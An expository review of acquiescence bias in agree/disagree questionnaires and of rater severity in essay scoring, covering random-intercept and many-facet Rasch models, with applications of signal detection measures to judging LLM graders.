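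Vigil-Colet and colleagues show the same thing with real respondents. They randomly gave 619 students one of two versions of a questionnaire meant to measure physical, verbal and indirect aggression. The standard version had 12 forward-keyed and 11 reverse-keyed items, and in the other version they had rewritten all the reversed items as forward ones. In the standard version, the forward-keyed items on indirect aggression correlated at 0.39 with the forward-keyed items on physical aggression but at only 0.16 with the reversed items on indirect aggression, so the direction of the wording mattered more than the subject. A factor analysis also put many forward-keyed items on physical and indirect aggression in one group and many reversed ones in another.

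The all-forward version produced the three expected groups, and the mixed version produced them about as clearly and reliably once the team had removed acquiescence statistically. The versions were assigned at random, so there is no reason to think that students who got the all-forward version were less prone to acquiescence, but their data could not reveal it.

A different mistake is to keep the reversed items and treat the poor fit as evidence of separate traits. Some researchers have concluded that positive and negative self-esteem are separate traits because the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items formed separate groups. According to Nieto and colleagues, two simulation studies found that such a split can appear even when only 10% of respondents answer the reversed items carelessly.

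### Screening respondents

Many questionnaires contain balanced scales on several subjects, and a psychologist studying one subject can use the scales on the others to look for yea-sayers. In the experiments with reversed statements, about 22% of people agreed with both versions, so a single contradiction is weak evidence of yea-saying. But if contradictions on different subjects were independent, only about one person in 2,000 would agree with both sides of five pairs, so someone who does is probably yea-saying or not reading the statements.

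With unrelated scales, the trait of interest can't distort the result. But acquiescence on one subject correlates only about 0.34 with acquiescence on another, so the screen will miss many people who acquiesce on the scale that matters and flag some who don't. Excluding the flagged respondents can also distort the sample, because people who struggle with negations contradict themselves too. Carelessness also produces contradictions, so Weijters and colleagues prefer to measure acquiescence by agreement with a varied set of items.

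### Taking "agree" out of the answers

A questionnaire can also avoid acquiescence by not asking for agreement. *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality*, a literature review, compares "Do you agree or disagree that your health is good?", which invites acquiescence, with "How good or bad is your health?", which has "good" and "bad" as answers and contains no statement to agree with. Answer options that name the quality being measured are called item-specific.

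The item-specific question is also simpler to answer. In the agree/disagree version, respondents have to judge their health and then turn that judgment into a degree of agreement. A person in excellent health might disagree that their health is "good" because they consider it better than good.

In *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*, Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010) tested the two formats in survey experiments in several countries. They asked people the same questions in more than one format and used the correlations to estimate how much of the variation in answers reflected the opinion itself. The item-specific questions gave better data. *The Choice of Response Scales*, Sociometric Research Foundation's summary of these and similar experiments, calls them "much better" in most countries and adds that giving agree/disagree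 questions more than five options did not help.

The American National Election Study, a major survey of US voters, has adopted item-specific options, as Lelkes and Weiss (2015) note in *Much ado about acquiescence*. But the better data these options produce doesn't prove that they reduce acquiescence, because some of the gain could come from the simpler task. They also still allow confirmation bias, since "How good is your health?" may lead respondents to think of their good days.

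### Correcting the answers statistically

If a questionnaire already uses agree/disagree items, the psychologist can try to estimate each person's δ and remove it. The simplest method is centering, which Rammstedt used on the Big Five items. It has three steps:

1. Take pairs of opposite items and average the person's answers to them without recoding.
2. Subtract the midpoint of the scale. The result is the acquiescence index.
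3. Subtract the index from every answer.

For example, someone answers 5 and 4 on two forward-keyed items and 4 and 3 on their opposites. The average is 4, so the index is 1, and the corrected answers are 4, 3, 3 and 2. The correction lowers the average of the forward-keyed items from 4.5 to 3.5, but the balanced trait score stays at 3.5 because the recoding had already cancelled the index. Centering matters for analyses of single items and of unbalanced groups of items. *Measuring single constructs by single items* also describes the alternative of leaving the answers unchanged and controlling for the index in every later analysis.

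The average should be taken over opposite pairs, not over all the items. On a questionnaire with eight forward-keyed and two reverse-keyed items, a sociable person with t = 1 and no tendency to agree answers 4 on the forward-keyed items and 2 on the others, for an average of 3.6. Centering on that average would treat 0.6 points of real sociability as yea-saying. Averaging over two opposite pairs gives the correct value of 3, but uses only four answers.

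Centering treats the average of a few noisy answers as the person's exact tendency to agree. Factor models instead treat the tendency as an unobserved quantity and estimate it from how answers vary together across many respondents.

Billiet and McClendon published an influential model of this kind in 2000. It needs balanced sets of items on two subjects. Each answer depends on the trait for its own subject and on a style factor, which raises agreement with every item by the same amount. Because the style factor covers both subjects, it can't be a peculiarity of one of them. To check that it was acquiescence, Billiet and McClendon related it to the number of times each person agreed with 14 items. Weijters and colleagues object that in studies like this one, the items in the count overlap heavily with the items in the model, so the check isn't independent.

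The random-intercept model, which Maydeu-Olivares and Coffman introduced in 2006, can work with a single trait. In an ordinary factor model, each item has an intercept, which is the answer expected from someone with an average level of the trait. The random-intercept model lets each person shift all of the intercepts up or down by their own amount:

> yᵢⱼ = μᵢ + δⱼ + λᵢtⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here yᵢⱼ is person j's answer to item i before recoding, and μᵢ is the item's average intercept. The person's shift, δⱼ, is the same for every item. The loading λᵢ is how strongly the item is related to the person's trait, tⱼ, and it is positive for forward-keyed items and negative for reversed ones. The last term, eᵢⱼ, is everything else, including noise. The model assumes the shift is unrelated to the trait.

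The covariances from the earlier table show how the model detects the shift. Two forward-keyed items have a covariance of 0.50, while a forward-keyed item and a reversed one have a covariance of −0.30. If the items are equally strong, averaging the two figures cancels the trait's contributions and leaves 0.10, the variance of δ. In practice, software fits all pairs of items at once, and the items don't have to be equally strong.

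Aichholzer (2014), in *Random intercept EFA of personality scales*, found that adding a random intercept made the Big Five structure clearer in two widely used personality questionnaires. *A validation of the Japanese adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2* also needed an acquiescence factor to describe the individual items properly, although the questionnaire is fully balanced. Yea-saying cancels out of a balanced total but is still present in each answer.

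A good fit for the random-intercept model shows that something shifts people's answers in the same direction on forward-keyed and reversed items, but the cause need not be acquiescence. Nieto and colleagues simulated data in which 40% of respondents gave inconsistent answers, because of carelessness, difficulty with the wording or acquiescence. The model fitted almost perfectly in all three cases.

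Adding a random intercept to the model also did not improve its estimates of people's true scores. With acquiescence, the estimated scores correlated at 0.95 with the uncontaminated ones whether or not the model included the intercept. With carelessness, the correlation was 0.93 without it and 0.90 with it. The simulated scales were balanced, so most of the distortion the model could remove had already cancelled out, though Nieto and colleagues call the result surprising. Some distortion also cannot be corrected. If a careless respondent misreads every reversed item, half the answers indicate a high trait level and half a low one, and no model can identify which half is right.

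### Unbalanced scales

Many questionnaires have more forward-keyed than reverse-keyed items. In *Comparing Methods for Modeling Acquiescence in Multidimensional Partially Balanced Scales*, de la Fuente and Abad (2020) simulated scales with about two forward-keyed items for every reverse-keyed one and compared the random-intercept model with one other correction for acquiescence.

The other method, by Lorenzo-Seva and Ferrando, starts from a balanced core of items. Adding up the unrecoded answers to the core cancels most of the trait and leaves mainly acquiescence, so an item's correlation with this sum shows roughly how strongly acquiescence affects that item. The method then uses the core to estimate acquiescence in the rest of the scale. Unlike the random-intercept model, it allows acquiescence to affect some items more than others.

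The random-intercept model came closer to the true structure than the balanced-core method in 79% of the simulated conditions. The balanced-core method performed badly when the reversed items were weaker measures of the trait, because the trait then no longer cancelled out of the core. The random-intercept model assumes that acquiescence shifts all items equally, so it did worse when the shift differed between forward-keyed and reversed items, but it still performed fairly well under most conditions.

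If all the items are forward-keyed, no method can separate acquiescence from the trait without information from other items, such as a separate set on unrelated subjects. Every covariance in the earlier example would then be 0.50, which could be 0.40 from the trait and 0.10 from acquiescence, 0.30 and 0.20, or any other split, and the data would fit each equally well.

### Does correction improve prediction?

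Cleaner scores should predict other things better, such as exam marks. Hernández-Dorado and colleagues worked out how much better. If a test corrects fully for acquiescence, its correlation with an outside outcome still falls short of the true correlation because of noise:

> observed correlation = true correlation / √(1 + 1/I)

I is the test's total information, the sum of each item's squared trait loading divided by its noise variance. If the true correlation is 0.50 and the items are strong (trait loadings of 0.7 and acquiescence loadings of 0.2), the observed correlation would be about 0.45 with four items and 0.49 with 30. With weaker items (trait loadings of 0.5), it would be about 0.38 and 0.48. Without correction for acquiescence, the correlation would be slightly lower because the test score partly measures acquiescence.

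In their simulations, this additional loss was very small. The number of items explained 38% of the variation in how far the observed correlations were from the true ones, the strength of the items explained 14%, and whether the researchers corrected for acquiescence explained 0.1%. Correction usually helped slightly, but it made the results worse on unbalanced tests with only four items.

Real data give a similar picture:

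| Score and outcome | Respondents | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam anxiety and exam mark | 65 | −0.37 | −0.39 |
| Aggression and a matrix reasoning test | 532 | −0.10 | −0.15 |
| Aggression and a test of general knowledge | 532 | −0.14 | −0.18 |
| Effort in studying and grades | 329 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Conscientiousness and grades | 329 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Self-esteem and grades | 329 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

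The top three rows come from Hernández-Dorado and colleagues. The bottom three come from Nieto and colleagues, who used the random-intercept model on balanced scales. Only the correlations with aggression changed noticeably. All nine correlations that Hernández-Dorado and colleagues calculated between aggression and intelligence became stronger, though several of the tests overlap.

One possible reason is that this is the questionnaire on which people yea-say more to reversed items than to forward ones. Yea-sayers therefore get aggression scores that are too low. If students with lower test scores acquiesce more, this would hide part of the negative correlation, and correction would restore it. For a well-balanced scale of reasonable length, however, correction seems to improve prediction only slightly, even when it greatly improves the fit of the factor model.

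### How much data the methods need

Acquiescence has only a small effect on any one answer, so estimating it for one person takes many items. Hernández-Dorado and colleagues cite an estimate that it causes 3–5% of the variation in answers to personality and attitude items. If it causes 4% and noise causes 50%, an index from two pairs of opposite items has a reliability of only about 0.24. Ten pairs would give about 0.62, and 30 pairs about 0.83. Short tests are also a problem for the factor models. In Nieto's simulations, when inconsistent respondents got only 10% of the items wrong, the random-intercept model produced a usable solution for the shortest tests less than a third of the time.

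The factor models also need many respondents because they work from covariances across people. In the simulations by de la Fuente and Abad, the random-intercept model's typical error in a trait loading fell from 0.056 with 200 respondents to 0.030 with 1,000.

Even with more respondents, the random-intercept model can test only whether people differ in yea-saying, not whether they yea-say on average. It sets the average δ to zero and estimates only how much δ varies between people. If everyone leaned towards "agree" by the same half point, the model would add half a point to every μᵢ, and the estimated acquiescence would be zero.

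The factor models analyze differences between respondents, so they can't be used with a single respondent, such as one LLM grader. The index from opposite pairs can still be computed, and it picks up a constant lean towards "agree". But one respondent's answers can't show whether the pairs are equally strong opposites, so a psychologist has to establish that with other respondents or with items whose correct answers are known.

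## Lenient and severe raters in essay scoring

A respondent's answer to "I enjoy meeting new people" can only be compared with that person's other answers. Essay scores are easier to analyze because several people can mark the same essay, and any difference between their marks must come from the raters.

### Leniency and other rating habits

Researchers generally consider severity and leniency the most widespread and damaging ways in which raters distort scores, according to *Rater effects* (Eckes, 2017). Saal, Downey and Lahey wrote about rater distortions in 1980, and *Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement* (Myford and Wolfe, 2003) catalogued some 75 years of research on them.

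Suppose experts give an essay 5 out of 5 for argument, 3 for evidence and 2 for grammar. A lenient rater might give it 5, 4 and 3. A rater with a central tendency avoids the ends of the scale and might give 4, 3 and 3. Halo means that a general impression affects every criterion, so a rater who loved the argument might give 5, 5 and 4. Drift is a change over time, so a rater who gives 5, 3 and 2 on Monday might give the same essay 4, 2 and 1 on Friday.

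Leniency and halo can both raise an essay's marks. To separate them, we need an essay with a weak argument but good grammar, because halo would lower the grammar mark and leniency would raise it. According to Eckes and Jin (2022), the common signs of halo across many essays are high correlations between the marks for different criteria and little variation among the marks for each essay. Neither sign is conclusive, since people who argue well often write grammatically too.

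A yes/no criterion has no middle category, so central tendency can't occur in its usual form, but leniency, halo and drift can still occur.

### Lenient compared with whom?

Researchers can compare a rater with the other raters or with an outside standard, usually a set of benchmark ratings that expert raters have agreed on for a range of typical essays.

Most studies measure a rater's leniency against the other raters, which hides any leniency they share. If everyone on a panel scores essays one point too high, nobody on it looks lenient. High agreement doesn't rule this out because, as Eckes points out, raters can agree closely and still be wrong.

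A whole team of raters can be severe together. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, studied teams marking a high-school economics exam, each under a "table leader". One team was significantly more severe than the others, according to *Rater Accuracy and Training Group Effect*. A member of that team who compared scores only with teammates would have had no reason to think their own marking was severe.

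### The many-facet Rasch model

Comparing average marks works if all the raters mark the same essays. In a large exam they don't, and a rater with a low average may be severe or may have received weak essays. The many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre introduced in 1989, tries to separate these explanations by placing the quality of the work, the difficulty of the item and the severity of the rater on one scale. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, give the formula in symbols. In words, it is:

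> log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = quality − item difficulty − rater severity − category threshold

Pₖ is the probability that the rater gives score k, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the next score down. The threshold is how hard it is to get from one score to the next, and it is the same for every rater. In an exam, "quality" is the essay writer's ability. The unit of the scale is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds.

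A yes/no criterion has only one step, from no to yes, so we can set the threshold to zero. Suppose that quality minus difficulty is 0.5, which means that the work is slightly better than it needs to be. A lenient rater has a severity of −1 and a severe rater has a severity of +1:

> lenient rater: 0.5 − (−1) = 1.5, so the probability of yes is 1 / (1 + e^−1.5) = 0.82
>
> severe rater: 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the probability of yes is 1 / (1 + e^0.5) = 0.38

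A rater of average severity would say yes with probability 0.62.

The same two raters hardly differ on clear cases. If quality minus difficulty is −5, the lenient rater says yes about 2% of the time and the severe one about 0.2%. Leniency in this model therefore shows up mainly on borderline work. A rater who often accepts work that plainly fails would need a severity of around −5, and would then accept almost all borderline work too. If a rater often accepts plainly failing work but rejects a fair share of borderline work, leniency in this sense doesn't explain the pattern.

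### Why raters have to share essays

Suppose the lenient and the severe rater mark the same essays independently. On some essays both say yes or both say no, and these reveal little about how the two raters differ. On the rest, exactly one of them says yes. The ratio of the two kinds of disagreement is:

> P(lenient yes, severe no) / P(lenient no, severe yes) = e^(1 − (−1)) = e² ≈ 7.4

Because both raters judged the same essay, its quality and difficulty don't affect which of them is more likely to have said yes when they disagree. The lenient rater should be the one saying yes in about 88 out of 100 disagreements. The Council of Europe's *Reference Supplement to the Manual for Relating Language Examinations* (2009) calls this kind of independence the most important advantage of Rasch models, though it holds only if the data fit the model.

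If the two raters share no essays, the method cannot distinguish a harsh rater who marked good essays from an average rater who marked mediocre ones. Adding one logit to a rater's severity and to the quality of every essay that rater marked leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged.

Two raters who share no essays can still be compared through a third rater who shares essays with both. Large exams usually give each essay to two raters and vary the pairs. For example, ten raters form 45 possible pairs, so with 1,080 essays each pair can share 24 and each rater marks 216. Less even arrangements also work, but Park (2011), in *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory*, notes that the estimates are worse for raters who mark few essays.

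Having raters score the same essays doesn't reveal leniency that they all share. If both raters above became one logit more lenient, the ratio would still be 7.4. Analysts normally set the raters' average severity to zero, much as the random-intercept model sets average acquiescence to zero, so a uniformly lenient group appears to have received better essays. To detect shared leniency, analysts have to add benchmark ratings, for instance by treating the expert panel as one more rater and fixing its severity at zero.

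### How much raters differ

Raters can score the same work very differently. In a 1961 study, Diederich, French and Carlton had 53 people judge 300 essays, and 94% of the essays received at least seven different scores. Hoyt and Kerns (1999) averaged 79 studies of many kinds of rating and found that 37% of the variation in scores came from the raters, counting both their general severity and their reactions to particular people. The figure was 49% for qualities that a rater has to infer, such as overall achievement. According to Chance's *The Grabovsky Curve*, the psychometrician Darrell Bock analyzed a California teachers' exam and found that raters varied as much as examinees did.

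Careful selection and training may not fix this. *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments* (Eckes, 2005) studied a German-language test for foreign applicants to universities in Germany. The raters were experienced language teachers who had been selected, trained with detailed guidelines and regularly monitored. Two of them independently marked each examinee's essay for global impression, treatment of the task and use of language.

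The 29 raters in the writing section spread over 4.26 logits of severity, about a third of the spread among examinees. In the speaking section, the 31 raters spread over 2.85 logits, more than a fifth of the spread among examinees. The harshest writing rater had a severity of 2.17 logits, and one of the most lenient had −2.08. If an average rater were equally likely to give an essay either of two neighboring levels, the model implies that, in choosing between those levels, this lenient rater would pick the higher one 89% of the time and the harshest rater 10% of the time.

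Eckes considers differences of this size normal for such tests and cites similar findings by Engelhard (1994) and others. But *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) provides a counterexample from a public collection of English student essays, each scored by two trained human raters. On average, the two raters differed by only about 1% of the score range, while the language models in the same study differed by 15–33%. However, if several people took turns as first and second rater, their individual severities would largely have averaged out.

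### What training changes

Shohamy, Gordon and Kraemer found in 1992 that trained raters were more reliable as a group than untained ones, while earlier experience with rating made no difference. Training mostly improves consistency, and differences in severity tend to remain.

Lumley and McNamara (1995) followed raters of an English test for health professionals over three occasions, the first two of which were training sessions. The raters still differed significantly in severity, and their severity also changed between occasions. Lumley and McNamara concluded that rater severity needs to be estimated separately for each administration of a test. Weigle and Barrett also found differences after training.

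A rater's severity can change within days. Congdon and McQueen (2000) analyzed the marks that 16 raters gave to 8,285 primary-school students over seven days and found that individual raters became harsher or more lenient from one day to another. McKinley and Boulet studied a clinical skills exam over three months, beginning with raters who had seemed stable, and found that some of them also drifted in severity.

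If training wears off, frequent feedback might keep raters consistent. Wilson and Case (2000) gave raters estimates of their own severity for half-day periods. Some raters responded better than others, and significant drift continued. Hoskens and Wilson then divided the marking into five successive periods and gave feedback to the table leaders, who passed it on to the raters. The raters moved towards the average, but a controlled comparison did not show that the feedback was responsible. Some of this movement would happen anyway, because an extreme severity estimate for one period is often partly noise.

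Eckes cites another study in which differences in severity within groups of raters persisted across three years. This is consistent with daily drift if each rater's severity varies around a fairly stable level. McNamara (1996) concluded that those who train raters should aim to make them internally consistent and otherwise "accept variability in stable rater characteristics as a fact of life", to be compensated for in some other way.

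Drift may matter less for a whole testing program than these studies suggest. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that essay raters became slightly harsher on some traits and moderately more lenient on others over three administrations. Together, these changes moved students' final scores by less than one point, on scales that spanned 432 to 582 points. Measurement Incorporated is a scoring company, so it may have an interest in finding that scores are stable, and opposite drifts can cancel in a final score while still affecting particular marks. Even so, the result suggests that drift can be statistically significant and still have very little effect on final scores.

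### Precision and cut-offs

The basic Rasch model gives each rater one number, severity, but two equally severe raters can differ in how well they tell good essays from bad ones. Lawrence DeCarlo's rater model has separate terms for severity and this ability. It borrows from signal detection theory, which began as a way to describe how people detect faint signals in noise.

In the model, every essay truly belongs to one of the levels in the scoring guide. A rater forms only an impression of the essay's quality, and impressions of equally good essays vary. The rater chooses a score by comparing the impression with personal cut-offs between the levels. With four levels, for example, there are three cut-offs, and an impression between the lowest two leads to a score of 2.

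The rater's precision, d, is the distance between the average impressions that essays at neighboring quality levels make. The positions of the cut-offs reflect the rater's severity. A lenient rater has low cut-offs, so essays earn high scores more easily. Central tendency can also appear in the cut-offs, as a very low bottom one and a very high top one.

Here is what three invented raters would do with an essay that truly deserves a 3, if impressions follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1:

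| Rater | Gives 1 | Gives 2 | Gives 3 | Gives 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise (d = 2), cut-offs midway between levels | 0% | 16% | 68% | 16% |
| Precise (d = 2), all cut-offs lower by 1 | 0% | 2% | 48% | 50% |
| Imprecise (d = 1), cut-offs midway between levels | 7% | 24% | 38% | 31% |

The imprecise rater gives the essay an undeserved 4 almost twice as often as the precise rater with midway cut-offs. But the imprecise rater's average score is 2.9, slightly below what the essay deserves, so the extra 4s don't show that this rater is lenient.

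*Studies of a Latent-Class Signal-Detection Model for Constructed-Response Scoring* (DeCarlo, 2008) applies the model to data from several tests run by the Educational Testing Service. *A Latent Class Signal Detection Model for Rater Scoring with Ordered Perceptual Distributions* (DeCarlo and Zhou, 2020) presents a later version that allows a rater to separate some levels better than others. For example, a rater might easily tell a 1 from a 2 but struggle to tell a 3 from a 4.

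In simulations, Park varied the raters' severity or precision and checked how often the model still assigned essays to the right level. Changes in severity made very little difference, and changes in precision mattered more. This makes sense because the model can adjust for a rater's low cut-offs by treating a 4 from that rater as weaker evidence of excellence, but it can't recover distinctions that an imprecise rater never noticed. An ordinary average of the marks makes no such adjustment, so it includes the full effect of each rater's severity.

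The model also has no answer key, so it infers the true levels from patterns in the raters' scores. Treating these as the levels the scoring guide describes is an assumption.

### Benchmark essays, double scoring and monitoring

Exam organizers try to limit rater error before, during and after marking. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* recommends starting with the rubric, since explicit criteria leave less for raters to interpret. Benchmark essays give raters examples of each level. If organizers mix benchmark essays in with the essays being marked, they can compare each rater's scores with the experts' scores and detect leniency that the whole panel shares.

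Double scoring is common. Park cites a 1998 survey in which 78.4% of the US state education departments that used open-ended questions had at least two raters score each answer. Averaging the scores of two randomly paired raters reduces the effect of severity differences by about 29%. On some large tests, a third rater also scores the answer when the first two differ by two points or more. But two lenient raters will usually agree, so a third rater usually won't be brought in to correct their scores.

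More ratings of the same essay also improve the measurement of a writer less than one might expect. In simulations by Casabianca and Wolfe (2017), the number of tasks each examinee completed had the biggest effect on accuracy, and the number of ratings per answer had almost none. A second rater can correct a misreading, but both raters are looking at the same essay, and the writer may have written it on a bad day. The hierarchical rater model of Patz et al. (2002) accounts for this by treating the quality of each answer as a separate unknown between the writer's ability and the raters' scores. The argument doesn't apply if the aim is to judge one particular text, such as whether a contract contains a termination clause, because that doesn't depend on what else the author has written.

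Harsher marking and weaker students both lower the average mark, so organizers who monitor drift between years need to tell them apart. They can do this by having current raters rescore answers from an earlier occasion. The answers haven't changed, so any systematic difference in the scores comes from the raters. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, discuss how to choose the old answers. Taking equal numbers from each score level gives more information about rare scores than sampling in proportion to how often each score occurred. But the sample then no longer resembles the original mix of students, so the statistics have to allow for that.

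### Adjusting the scores

Once a model has estimated each rater's severity, it can calculate the score that an examinee would have received from a rater of average severity. In Facets, the program that Eckes used, this happens automatically, as Winsteps' *Rater misbehavior* explains. Here are four examinees from the German writing test. The official levels run up to 5, and an average of at least 4.5 earned a 5:

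| Examinee | Average of the marks | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| 616 | 4.50 | 4.85 |
| 504 | 4.50 | 4.03 |
| 257 | 4.67 | 4.65 |
| 813 | 4.33 | 4.65 |

Examinee 504 had two of the most lenient raters on the panel, and examinee 813 had the harshest rater and another who was slightly harsh. Adjusting for rater severity lowers 504's score from 5 to 4 and raises 813's from 4 to 5.

Across the whole writing section, adjusting for rater severity would have changed the level of 183 examinees (13.5%), lowering 140 and raising 43. In the speaking section, it would have changed 17.1% of the levels, most of them upwards. The adjustment removes the effect of which raters an examinee happened to get, but it compares each rater only with this panel's average, so it can't show whether the panel as a whole was right.

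Adjusting for rater severity also requires recent estimates of it. In a clinical skills exam, Harik and colleagues (2009) found that estimates from the same period, or from one or two months earlier, improved the scores, but estimates five or six months old were useless or even made the scores worse. *Two methods for the practical analysis of rating data* (2003) concludes that models that correct for individual raters had not been very successful in practice. It combines two independent ratings into one that is more likely to be right.

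### Is a rater equally severe on all work?

A common objection to these adjustments is that they treat each rater's severity as constant. If a rater is harsh about grammar and lenient about arguments, or harsh only with some students, a single correction will be too large for some marks and too small for others.

Eckes tested this by counting the combinations in which the marks differed from the model's predictions by at least two standard errors. Chance alone should produce this in about 5% of cases. The figure for combinations of a rater and an examinee was 3.6% in writing and 2.6% in speaking. It was 37.9% for combinations of a rater and a writing criterion, and 15.4% for combinations of a rater and a speaking task. The raters therefore seem to have treated examinees fairly evenly but applied different standards to different criteria.

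The finding about criteria is solid, but the one about examinees is weaker than it looks. In the writing section, each rater-examinee pair had only three marks, whereas each rater-criterion pair had about 90. With three marks, only a very large deviation would stand out. Each essay also had only two raters, so if one was unusually generous towards it, the model would have attributed part of that generosity to the essay's quality.

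Tests on groups of examinees draw on more data. Eckes found no sign that the raters as a group favored men or women, and no individual writing rater showed a significant bias after correction for the number of comparisons. Other studies found that severity depends on the circumstances. Hughes and Keeling (1984) reported that an essay gets higher marks when it follows a poor one, and that giving raters model essays for comparison didn't remove the effect. Chase (1986) found that marks depended on the student's gender and race, the handwriting, and the rater's expectations.

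The harm from uneven severity depends on how the marks are used. For example, a rater with a severity of −1 on argument and +1 on grammar has an average severity of zero, so a single correction for average severity wouldn't change the marks. Yet on work slightly better than borderline, this rater would say yes to 82% of the argument criteria and 38% of the grammar criteria. The rater's totals would still be roughly comparable with an average rater's if every essay had the same number of both kinds of criteria, but not if the mix differed from task to task, as it does in many of the rubrics that language models apply.

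The many-facet model can account for raters being more severe on some criteria than others by giving each rater a separate severity for each criterion. For the German writing test, that would mean estimating 87 severities instead of 29, which is feasible with thousands of marks. The same approach doesn't work for a rater's leniency towards a single essay, because each rater normally marks an essay only once, and that mark can be checked only against someone else's reading of the same essay.

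## Telling acquiescence, leniency and weak discrimination apart

Acquiescence, leniency and poor fault-finding all produce the same wrong "yes" on an ordinary criterion. Asking the opposite question as well exposes acquiescence, but distinguishing leniency from poor fault-finding requires gold labels and signal detection theory.

### One error, two statements

Suppose a response contains one factual error, and a grader judges two statements about it in separate conversations:

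| Grader | "The response is free of factual errors" | "The response contains a factual error" |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | no | yes |
| Acquiescent | yes | yes |
| Lenient | yes | no |
| Nay-saying | no | no |

Exactly one of the statements is true, so the acquiescent and nay-saying graders contradict themselves. We can see this without knowing whether the response has an error. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) uses the same logic to test how language models handle negation in moral dilemmas. The two versions of a question have a known logical relation, so we know in advance which pairs of answers are coherent.

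The test also works on a whole batch of responses. If a grader is consistent, its rates of "yes" to the positive and negative statements add up to 100%, whatever the quality of the work. If a grader answers "yes" to the positive statement for 85% of responses and to the negative one for 40%, the rates add up to 125%, so it must have answered "yes" to both for at least 25% of responses.

As with questionnaire items, the two statements have to be exact opposites, which "well organized" and "badly organized" are not. The batch should also include some plainly bad work, to separate acquiescence from carelessness. A grader that overlooks the reversal answers yes to both statements for good work and no to both for bad work, while an acquiescent grader answers yes to both whether the work is good or bad.

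Reversing the wording of a statement can't expose leniency. A lenient grader that says yes to "this response is free of errors" for 95% of responses and yes to "this response contains errors" for the other 5% is consistent. An accurate grader would give the same answers if 95% of the responses were free of errors. To tell these graders apart, someone has to know which responses contain errors.

The lenient row of the table also describes a grader that misses the error because it doesn't know the relevant fact. Gold labels for this one response would show that the grader was wrong, but not whether it was lenient or missed the error.

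### Discrimination and the decision threshold

In signal detection theory, which DeCarlo's model applies to essay raters, a yes/no criterion needs only one cut-off, called the decision threshold. The grader says yes if its evidence that the criterion is met exceeds this threshold.

Let H be the true-positive rate and F the share of truly unmet criteria that the grader marks as met, which is one minus the true-negative rate. Then discrimination, d', and the decision threshold, c, are:

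> d' = z(H) − z(F)
>
> c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d' of 0 means the grader can't distinguish met from unmet criteria. A c of 0 means it makes both kinds of error equally often, and a negative c means it is biased toward answering yes.

For example, a grader that accepts 84% of met criteria and 16% of unmet ones has a d' of 2 and a c of 0. If its threshold drops by 1 and nothing else changes, it accepts 98% of met criteria and 50% of unmet ones. Its d' is still 2, but c is now −1.

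Separating sensitivity (d') from criterion (c) shows which correction a model needs. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied whether language models know when to use a tool. Two models had almost the same balanced accuracy on one benchmark, 0.65 and 0.64, but need opposite corrections. One rarely used the tool even when it should have, and the other used it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have.

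Separating c from d' is only useful if a change in readiness to say yes has little effect on d'. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested this by asking language models whether German texts came from a human or an AI. Changing the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80% moved c by 1.19 on average and d' by only 0.14. Changing the order of the answer options moved c by 0.78 and d' by 0.16. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports a similar pattern for refusals of unsafe requests. The separation is therefore good but imperfect, and c is a property of a model and its prompt together.

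Some of Laubrock's models had a negative d', meaning that they answered "AI" more often for human texts than for AI texts. Readiness to say yes can't cause this, because it makes "AI" answers more frequent for both kinds of text. A grader with a negative d' is using the wrong evidence, for instance by treating a fault as a merit.

### Two published graders

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) tested a much more accurate grader than the graders of programming feedback that Jain and colleagues studied. This grader, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged whether short science answers contained each of ten listed points. It wrongly accepted 10.4% of the missing points and wrongly rejected 0.1% of the present ones.

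| | Typical grader in Jain and colleagues | Grader in Zhu |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate (H) | 96% | 99.9% |
| True-negative rate | 25% | 89.6% |
| z(H) | 1.75 | 3.09 |
| z(F) | 0.67 | −1.26 |
| Discrimination (d') | 1.1 | 4.3 |
| Decision threshold (c) | −1.2 | −0.9 |

Both graders accept work readily, but the programming grader is also poor at telling good work from bad. If we could move both thresholds to zero, Zhu's grader would be right about 98% of the time on met and unmet criteria alike. The programming grader would be right about 70% of the time on each, so it would catch many more faults but also reject about 30% of the valid feedback. Part of the gap comes from the tasks, because the points in Zhu's test appear word for word in the answers that contain them, which makes them much easier to check than advice about a student's code.

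A higher true-negative rate can come from stricter grading rather than better discrimination. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strictest model in Jain and colleagues' study, correctly rejected 53.5% of invalid feedback, more than any other model, but accepted only 83.8% of valid feedback, the lowest figure. These rates give a d' of about 1.07 and a c of about −0.45. Its discrimination was therefore about the same as the typical grader's, and it caught more faults mainly because it rejected feedback more often.

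Estimates of d' and c become unstable when a rate is close to 100%. Zhu's grader made 85 errors in 1,800 verdicts, and the published rates imply that only one of them was a wrong rejection. With no wrong rejections, z(H) would be infinite. The usual correction, which Dong and colleagues also use, adds 0.5 to the number of "yes" verdicts and 1 to the number of cases before calculating each rate. With this correction, Zhu's grader has a d' of about 4.2. It would be 4.5 with no wrong rejections and 4.0 with three. The grader is clearly good at this task, but its d' is not reliable to one decimal place.

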